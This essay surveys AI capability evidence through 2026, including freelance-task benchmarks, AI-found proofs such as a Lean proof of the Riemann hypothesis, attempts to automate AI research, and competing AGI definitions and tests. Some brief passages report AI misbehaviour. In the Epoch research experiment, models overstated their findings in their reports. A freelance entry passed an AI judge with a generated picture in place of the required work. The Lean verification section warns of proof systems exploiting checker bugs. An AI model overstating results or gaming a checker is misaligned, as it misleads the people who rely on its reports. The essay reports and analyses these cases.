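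In October 2025 the best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Hinchcliffe, who cites Anthropic. Better models explain only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, because the testers also improved the harness, the software that gives a model its input and tools. They added a second agent that criticised each piece of work until the first agent had fixed it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while other models had $50.

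Even so, this is the strongest evidence so far against the factual part of the common claim. Most of these projects have no automatic score, developers can't train on the private set, and the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Developers may well train on similar work, with an AI model as the judge. A judge of this kind built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's entries, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. One entry included an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator instead of the 3D model it was supposed to show. Still, the judge ranked the models almost correctly, and a flawed ranking may be enough to train on.

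The time a task takes a person doesn't consistently predict whether AI can do it. Longer jobs are harder for AI on METR's software tasks, but on the freelance projects, success did not fall as the professional's hours rose. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music and at playtesting a real-time game. A person who could do the art or coding might not be able to do the transcription or playtesting either, so a gap in what models can do is not necessarily a sign of missing intelligence.

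Freelance projects are also easier than jobs in that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). The index leaves out anything that requires talking to the client.

### A common ability or many trained skills

On one reading, a common ability is growing, and secondary obstacles such as clumsy mouse control make the profile uneven. The freelance results give this some support. Epoch AI, the research group behind the one-number model, publishes a rescaled version of it called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The two scored about 21.3% and 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2 was around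 five points ahead of Astra on Epoch's index, with overlapping margins of error, and completed twice as many freelance projects. A lead that small can produce a difference that large where the model's S-shaped curve is steep.

On the other reading, developers are training many skills one after another, and the common factor is their effort. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has said that every kind of problem tried so far could be solved with current methods and enough effort. That record is impressive, but it shows what people can train a model to do, which is hard to distinguish from general ability by looking only at scores. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went in six months from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. One can't say which reading this favours without knowing whether anyone trained the models on that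 game or similar ones.

The cleanest test for a common ability would be to take two copies of a model, give one reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming only, and compare them on contract law or on planning a building site. If there is a common ability, the copy with the extra training should do better on those tasks too. The early comparison of o1 with its predecessor was a rough version of this test, and its result was mixed. Another test is to count how many examples a model needs to learn an unfamiliar skill. That number should fall from one generation to the next if the common ability is growing.

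Fresh versions of old tests offer weaker evidence that is easier to get. OpenAI's GDPval consists of work tasks from many occupations, and its tasks are public. Mercor, a company that sells training data and tests to AI developers, wrote an extended version and ran five models on both:

| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
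| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

The new version may be harder, which would lower every score, but that would not so easily explain why Fable 5 moved from last place on the original to first on the new one. Fable 5 lost 13 points, while the other models lost between 23 and 27. The others might have trained more closely on tasks like the public ones, but results for five models from one vendor's page can't establish that.

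If a common ability underlies a model's skills, the gaps between its best and worst subjects should also shrink as it improves, but they had not disappeared by November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested new models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering, a field with plenty of data and automatic checks, where the three conditions would predict strength. So neither explanation fits all the results. I think both processes are at work, but the common ability is smaller than a single index makes it look.

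### Whether AGI has already arrived

In 2026 some people argued that the question was out of date because current agents already count as AGI. In most subjects that involve a computer, an agent can take an instruction in plain language, work on it for hours and correct its own errors. It can also do some AI research, and so help to improve its successors. On this view, developers can overcome the remaining weaknesses by spending more. They can give an agent that learns slowly more attempts, and train it to do whatever it can't yet do.

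Whether the claim holds depends partly on definitions, as Aguilera Briones found for slightly older systems. It holds if we count tasks, but not if we require the versatility of an educated adult. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which an educated adult would not.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in a later round met the standard for an employee, not even these two, which lead Epoch's index. One small research organisation is a narrow sample of employers, but the tasks are ordinary for people with the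 right training.

More attempts and more training have already made up for many weaknesses, which makes the argument from cost harder to answer. But a new employee learns an unfamiliar job with some instruction and a few weeks of practice, whereas a model may need engineers to build a training environment for it. As long as models depend on engineers in this way, some of the generality comes from the engineers. The objection would lose most of its force if agents could set up such training themselves when they met a job they could not do.

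## Mathematics and AI research: work that can and cannot be checked

Engineers have to build a new training environment for many jobs, but in mathematics a single program can check proofs from almost every branch of the subject. In 2026 AI solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is separate from vision, language and games, so these results could mean that progress has spread beyond tasks that can be scored automatically, or that mathematics has become one of those tasks. Research on AI itself is a useful comparison because AI companies badly want to automate it and only part of it can be scored automatically.

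### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. For example, a number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. A proof that the sum of two even numbers, a = 2k and b = 2m, is also even has to supply a whole number that gives a + b when doubled. The kernel accepts a proof that supplies k + m, because 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), and rejects one that supplies k × m. Proofs of hard theorems contain very many such steps, and most build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already written in Lean.

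In reinforcement learning, a developer can reward a model when the kernel accepts its proof. Checking only the final answer, as DeepSeek's program did, requires a known answer and also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right number. With a proof checker, a model can practise on questions that nobody has answered.

This kind of practice fails if the theorem is too hard, because the model has no successful attempts to learn from. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, avoided this by practising on easier problems. A language model translated many of them into Lean, and AlphaProof learned to prove or disprove them using a method based on AlphaZero's. For the hardest contest problems, it also practised on variations of each problem.

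Some of the 2026 results came from systems built differently from AlphaProof. In May, OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In such cases the model writes the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and any Lean version comes afterwards, as a test of the finished proof.

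### From unit distances to the Fourier transform

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, with results in fields as far apart as coding theory and group theory. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on 1 September, used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released many more results on 6 October. Torres' news digest, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), reports that there were 377, most from a single prompt.

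On 26 October OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and limits how sharply waves can focus. The model had found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed a day later. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. This conjecture says that a set containing a needle pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the set has no area or volume. Human mathematicians proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The same release included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many arguments that particular problems have no fast algorithm.

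The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since the 1960s the standard method has taken about n log n steps for n measurements. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes AI-generated algorithms, published by OpenAI on 6 October, that compute the transform and multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer steps. Experts had widely believed that no method could beat n log n for multiplication. On 24 November OpenAI found the exact limit for the transform in the standard model, which counts simple arithmetic operations. Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method can use fewer. For a million measurements log n is about 20, so the count falls from roughly 20 million to 4.5 million. This comparison ignores constant factors, which could cancel the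 saving in practice. A computer has checked a Lean version of this proof, too.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a formula estimates how many there are up to any given limit. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula's estimate is off by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which for a trillion is a million. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that this is the best possible bound on the error. Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals zero) determine the error. He conjectured that all of them, apart from some trivial ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2.

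On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the same statement to a larger family of functions. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Williams (2026) noted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

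A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles, that its final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement, and that the proof does not exploit a flaw in Lean. To check for such a flaw, they ran the exported proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false theorem. These checks matter more when a machine has written the code, since a system trained to get past a checker might learn to use a bug or to prove a subtly different statement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the work on his university's servers and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

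The proof works by contradiction. The larger a zero's real part, the faster its contribution to the error in the prime count grows. A zero with real part 0.6 contributes a term that grows like x^0.6, which at x = 10^20 is 100 times √x. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the construction of a weighted count of primes whose error stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be arbitrarily small. This bound holds throughout stretches of numbers that start arbitrarily far out. A zero with real part above 1/2 would push the error past the bound in one of those stretches, so there is no such zero. The zeros also come in pairs mirrored across the line at 1/2, so there are none on the other side either.

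Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving the ceiling. Alpöge and Claude adapted an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis, one about the number of solutions to certain equations. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as five zeros, there can be at most 20 solutions. But repeated zeros depend on derivatives, and whole numbers can't be differentiated. As a substitute, Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. They chained these together so that each link takes the place of one more repetition. Claude proposed making the chain about √x links long, which Alpöge has called the most astonishing step.

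It is hard to say whether this counts as a new concept. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that in March 2026 Terence Tao thought such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. In October Tao still considered it out of AI's reach. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, writes that as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares it to the brute-force search with which Deep Blue won at chess. That comparison undervalues the proof, because using theta lifts to carry Stepanov's argument over to whole numbers looks very much like the new connection Tao had in mind. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited by Torres, says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people know all of it well, which gives a model trained on the literature an obvious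 advantage.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that, unlike other recent AI results, this proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, chose the analogy with Stepanov and steered the work towards the setting in which it succeeded. Claude then supplied technical knowledge that he lacked. So the proof is strong evidence of what a model can do when given a good direction, but weaker evidence that it can find one itself. OpenAI's single-prompt results are better evidence of independent work, although people still chose the problems.

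### A proof nobody understands

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that AI companies treat these problems as a benchmark, whereas for mathematicians a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem required new insight, which years of talks and simplifications then turned into something a student could learn. If machines produce solutions without the insight, a solution no longer indicates understanding. The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce results and leave no time to credit earlier work. The Navier–Stokes result had just caused a dispute of this kind. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related research with Alpöge,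 publicly asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from them.

Reports from specialists who have tried to read AI proofs partly support the objection. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* reports that one of OpenAI's papers explained routine preparations at length and then introduced the crucial idea deep in the text, without comment. It also reports that having a Lean proof did not help in understanding the paper. A written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide to it, written with the help of three AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen unproved statements. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of the central arithmetic bound.

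In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that a machine-checked theorem is another such tool. That is true of any single theorem, but a field in which nobody has digested the main results would be new. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, gives the more convincing reply. He agrees that understanding is the goal, but finds it strange to blame machines for producing results efficiently when universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers and results. He also doubts that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without becoming good at anything deeper. As a remedy, Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving academic credit for a good explanation much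 as for a new proof.

Later events also suggest that people can come to understand an AI proof after it is announced. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein checked this version and found that it proves the same five theorems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had already made sense of an earlier AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis.

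Shortening a proof can be scored automatically, however, since a program can count the lines and the kernel can confirm that the proof still holds. There is no automatic test of whether a reader understands why the theorem is true. Mathematics therefore contains both kinds of work, and in 2026 AI was far ahead of people at some of the checkable tasks while its explanations still frustrated experts. The same models do both, so a general lack of ability can't explain the difference. Developers may have put less effort into exposition. They could train models for it by asking mathematicians to rank explanations, as they once asked people to rank answers in conversation.

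### How well AI does AI research

AI research also includes both kinds of work. A program can measure how well a new training method performs, but an expert has to judge whether an experiment answers the question behind it.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their findings.

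Epoch also tried two newer models that already had information about the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, so at least part of the difficulty must lie in turning a known idea into a working method. One training method is a narrow basis for judging AI research as a whole, and developers have since released stronger models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly. Still, the gap between the agents' engineering and their judgement is what one would expect if models learn most from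 work they can test. They get immediate feedback when a program crashes, but no error message when they choose a bad comparison.

Anthropic's own estimate is more favourable. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. This is a weak way to measure progress because an AI judge can share the blind spots of the AI it rates. Even so, the rise is too large to dismiss as noise if the same kind of rater produced both figures.

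The estimate is consistent with the two experiments. Research and development at an AI company includes much work that can be tested quickly, such as speeding up a program or finding out why a training run failed. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still contribute few of the most important ideas. Its share of the work is also a poor measure of how fast research is progressing, because the tasks it doesn't lead may delay everything else.

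### Is automatic scoring the dividing line?

A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unresolved until 2035. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the development of better AI. Yudkowsky adds that one could dismiss earlier successes by supposing that AI had solved the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That explanation works less well for the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance as the hard case. On his account, automatic scoring does separate work that is easy for AI from work that is hard, and a great deal of important work can be scored automatically.

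Epoch's experiment does not fit this account well, because a training method can be scored and the models still achieved little of the human gain. But the task did not allow quick, low-cost repetition, which is another of the three conditions for rapid progress. Testing an idea about training means training a network, which takes time and money, whereas the kernel can often check a short proof in seconds. Epoch's models also used only thousands of dollars, while OpenAI spent millions on Navier–Stokes. The low scores may partly reflect this small budget, since nobody knows how much of the human gain the models would have achieved with a thousand times the money.

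By contrast, success on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rose steeply even though they have no automatic score, perhaps partly because skills learned in checkable work carried over. The unit-distance proof also suggests that skills carry over, since it came from a general-purpose model. But developers train such models heavily on mathematics, so the proof is better evidence of one system's breadth than of transfer from unrelated skills.

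AI can therefore overtake the best people at work that can be scored automatically, though it also improves at other work. In March 2026, according to a summary published by OpenAI, Tao and the company's research chief Mark Chen agreed that AI was especially useful where verification was strong, and that research at the frontier still depended on human judgement. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis eight months later combined strong verification with human judgement. It also shows that mathematics should be added to the original list of vision, language and games, although AI succeeded in it under the same conditions as in Go.

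The remaining disagreement is about why models fall short in research. If the main obstacle is the cost of each attempt, results like Epoch's should improve quickly as experiments become cheaper and budgets grow. If it is judging what an experiment shows, more attempts will help much less with questions like those Kirgis and colleagues set, because an agent that cannot recognise a bad answer cannot pick the best of its attempts.

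## Scores on ten human mental abilities

Research uses many abilities at once, so when a model fails at a piece of research, it is hard to tell which ability it lacked. Psychologists have the same problem with people, so for more than a century they have designed short tests that each measure mainly one ability. *A Definition of AGI* adapts such tests to AI to produce a profile of what a model can and can't do compared with an educated adult. This makes it easier to look for a missing capability.

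### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but some scores correlate more closely than others. A person who can repeat a long string of digits will probably remember a long list of words, but may have a small vocabulary. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of related scores. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory draws on many factor analyses to arrange abilities in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests now follow it, at least loosely.

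*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and his co-authors used ten areas and left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Each area makes up 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

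Most areas consist of several small tests with pass marks. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, a model has to work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing one. It takes the test once with the puzzles described in words and once with pictures, each time earning one point for doing better than half of people or two for doing better than 90%. In a card-sorting test worth one point, the model learns only whether each choice was right. From that, it has to work out the rule and notice when the rule changes.

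The tests of memory storage take longer. A model might read a 3,000-word story, or learn a phone number or a procedure for cleaning up data. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, or a week's worth for some tests, it has to recall the information or carry out the procedure in a new session, so the material is no longer in its context window (the input it can consider at one time). The model can't use external tools such as internet search.

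### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

| Area (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 7 |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | 4 |
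| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | 6 |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **30** |

GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. Of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4, 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. Another 12 came from pictures and sound, including the 2 points gained in working memory. The version of GPT-4 in the table could not process pictures or sound, so much of that gain came from giving the model new kinds of input. These results only partly fit the common claim, because reading and writing, mathematics, pictures and sound account for 22 of the 30 points, but on-the-spot reasoning had the largest single gain, at 7 points.

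GPT-5 scored zero in only one area, storage, but in other areas it got no points on the tests of visual reasoning, rhythm, card sorting and avoiding invented facts. On some of these tests it did better than earlier models but still got no points, because a model gets none until it reaches the pass mark. The pass mark for SPACE, a spatial-reasoning test, is 80%. On part of that test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with a human average of 88.9% (Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*).

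The scale also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a later model would gain no points by proving the Riemann hypothesis. That is reasonable for a scale that measures whether a system has an educated adult's range of abilities, but it makes the total a poor measure of how useful or powerful a system is.

Scores for 2026 models would show which gaps have closed, but the project doesn't seem to have published any. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the November paper on cognitive coevolution still used the 2025 figures. The lack of new scores matters because the definition was meant to settle arguments about whether AGI has arrived. On 6 September, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, referring to GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary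 Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) provides some more recent evidence from a different set of tests. It estimates eight abilities for several systems. Two Gemini 3 models scored highest overall, but the systems had similar strengths and weaknesses despite their different overall levels. Knowledge of facts, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities. Planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, were among the weakest. Weaknesses shared by systems at different levels are more likely to come from how developers generally train such models than from flaws in one model.

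### Strengths that cover for weaknesses

Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. Their main example is using a long context window in place of lasting memory. A programmer can put an entire software project into the window, and the model will then answer questions about any part of it, as if from long experience with the project. But processing all that text takes a lot of computation, and too much material can make the model miss relevant details. It also retains nothing when the session ends. The researchers argue that this approach is inadequate for work that builds on weeks of experience.

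Internet search is the other example. A model that often invents facts can look them up instead, which improves its answers but not its recall. Search can't retrieve details of private experience, such as what a client said last month, unless somebody has put them into a database.

Contortions, which work around a missing capability, can make the gap hard to see. Someone who judges an agent by a day's finished work could conclude that its memory is fine, and would find the gap only when the work no longer fit in the context window. It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and treat every workaround as a sign of a serious gap. People rely on diaries and calculators, and nobody thinks an accountant with a spreadsheet can't add. If a workaround does everything the missing ability would do, without using too many resources, the gap no longer matters in practice.

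The workarounds had not reached that point by August 2026, according to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that add-on memory systems substantially improve what a model can retain and look up, but that the memory remains largely outside the model.

A blog post, *Continual Learning*, makes a related distinction between storing experiences and learning from them. A system that saves a phone number to a file and reads it back two days later hasn't become better at anything. Most of the storage tests measure this kind of recall. The rule against external tools gives internet search as an example, but it isn't clear whether the rule also excludes a notes file supplied with the model. If evaluators allowed such a file, a future model could earn most of the ten points without being able to learn a job.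 So although the score of zero is good evidence that a capability is missing, a full score wouldn't prove that a model had it.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's list also has ten entries, but it draws broadly on psychology and neuroscience rather than on one theory of test scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) names eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

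This list has no separate faculty for reading or mathematics, which earned GPT-5 20 of its 57 points. It puts reading comprehension under perception, and knowledge of science and mathematics under memory. Learning and memory are separate faculties, so a profile could show that a system remembers everything but never improves. The list leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware.

The testing protocol has three steps. First, the system does a wide range of tasks, each testing a particular ability. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, evaluators calculate the share of these adults that the system outperforms on each ability. A system might beat 95% of them at reasoning but only 5% at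 learning, and the protocol does not combine these figures into a total score.

This is a better comparison with people than the one in *A Definition of AGI*, whose pass marks come from many separate tests, but it is still only a plan. Burnell and colleagues' three profiles describe invented systems, and they acknowledge large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, social cognition and learning, the faculty most relevant to GPT-5's score of zero.

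DeepMind also takes a different view of workarounds. It would test the whole system with its built-in tools, since outsiders often can't separate a model from the software around it. DeepMind concedes that better software can then make the same model look more intelligent, and that a history test no longer measures memory when search is switched on.

Burnell and colleagues also admit that the link between the faculties and real work still has to be shown. For example, they expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but say that this needs evidence. The link can't be taken for granted, because agents can now complete many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index without remembering earlier ones. A fairer test of memory's importance would compare these projects with work that depends on months of dealings with the same client. If agents did equally well on both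 kinds of work, lasting memory would matter less than its place on the two lists suggests.

### Choosing the abilities and their weights

A century of research on people supports the CHC theory, but it doesn't determine how to score a machine. Aguilera Briones points out that researchers still have to choose how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what counts as a pass. Another scoring scheme that draws on CHC, in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), gives half of the total score to sensing and movement, so a system that scored zero on them could get at most 50%.

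Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that other weights would be reasonable, but they chose equal ones because nobody knows which abilities matter most in AI. In people, scores on puzzles like Raven's predict performance on many other tasks, but the same may not be true of machines.

A list derived from people could also leave out important abilities, because factor analysis can find only abilities in which people differ. Every healthy adult knows that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa, so everyone would get the same score on a test of this, and factor analysis would miss the ability. A machine could still lack it, as the weak results for object permanence suggest. *A Definition of AGI* partly covers this by testing whether a model can tell if events in a video are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models in 2025 did only slightly better than chance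 on this test.

Other abilities belong only to machines. DeepMind mentions sensing distance with lasers and producing images directly, and expects to revise its list as more appear. Neither list includes running 10,000 copies of a model on the same problem, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes.

The 2025 list includes memory but not the two capabilities in the common claim, goal-setting and knowledge representation. Its planning tests supply the goal, so a system could score 100% without ever choosing one. It omits knowledge representation because the tests measure what a system can do with its knowledge, not how the system stores it.

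### An average with a zero in it

If memory storage counted for 20% of the total and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall only from 57% to 51%. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a formula that penalises imbalance:

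AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is the score in one area. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further, and at p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. Fourati averages the results for p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. (He used an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5.)

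The idea is sensible, but the numbers depend on an arbitrary choice. One zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with a thousandth would give GPT-5 about 31%.

The choice of formula also affects how large an advance appears. Fourati simulated raising the storage score from 0% to 30% while leaving the other scores unchanged. The ordinary average rose from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean rose from 16% to about 55%. Neither increase is evidence of how much more a system with some lasting memory could do.

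### Forecasting from zero

*Continual Learning* argues that the zero makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive. Two zeros in a row show no upward trend that researchers could extrapolate.

Adam Khoja, another co-author of the definition, made a forecast anyway. In an essay, he and Laura Hiscott sorted the remaining gaps by the kind of advance each would need. They expected ordinary engineering to deal with vision, hearing, speed and invented facts. They thought storage would need a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model can't reach that score without earning more than half the marks for storage, so the forecast depends on that breakthrough. In a later note on the essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had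 made him more confident.

The table partly supports him. GPT-4 also scored zero for reasoning, and GPT-5 scored 7% two years later, so a zero is no reason to expect slow progress. But two models are too few to establish a trend in any area, and we can't predict from one past breakthrough how long the next will take. Forecasters would have more evidence if the storage tests gave partial credit, for instance by recording how many days of other experience a model can go through before it forgets the story.

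## ARC-AGI-3: games with no stated goal

Most of the tests in *A Definition of AGI* measure what a system can already do. François Chollet would rather measure how efficiently it learns something new. ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark he has helped design for this purpose, is a set of small video games without instructions. In March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1% on it. In September one of them scored 99.9%, but only when the software around it preserved its reasoning from one move to the next.

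### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, not as skill itself. If two programs play a board game equally well, but one needed ten million practice games and the other fifty, the second is more intelligent by this definition. The comparison is fair only if both started with the same knowledge, since a program with the winning strategy built in needs no practice. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, usually known as ARC Prize. Its 2026 paper *ARC-AGI-3* applies the same idea to AGI, which it defines as an AI that can learn every skill people can learn, and no less efficiently than they do.

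ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to delete every shape except the largest. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that psychologists think people have from early childhood, such as what counts as an object. People take about 30 seconds to solve one.

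Language models that answered without reasoning at length did badly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained on the benchmark's public puzzles, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several steps and take people about five minutes. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

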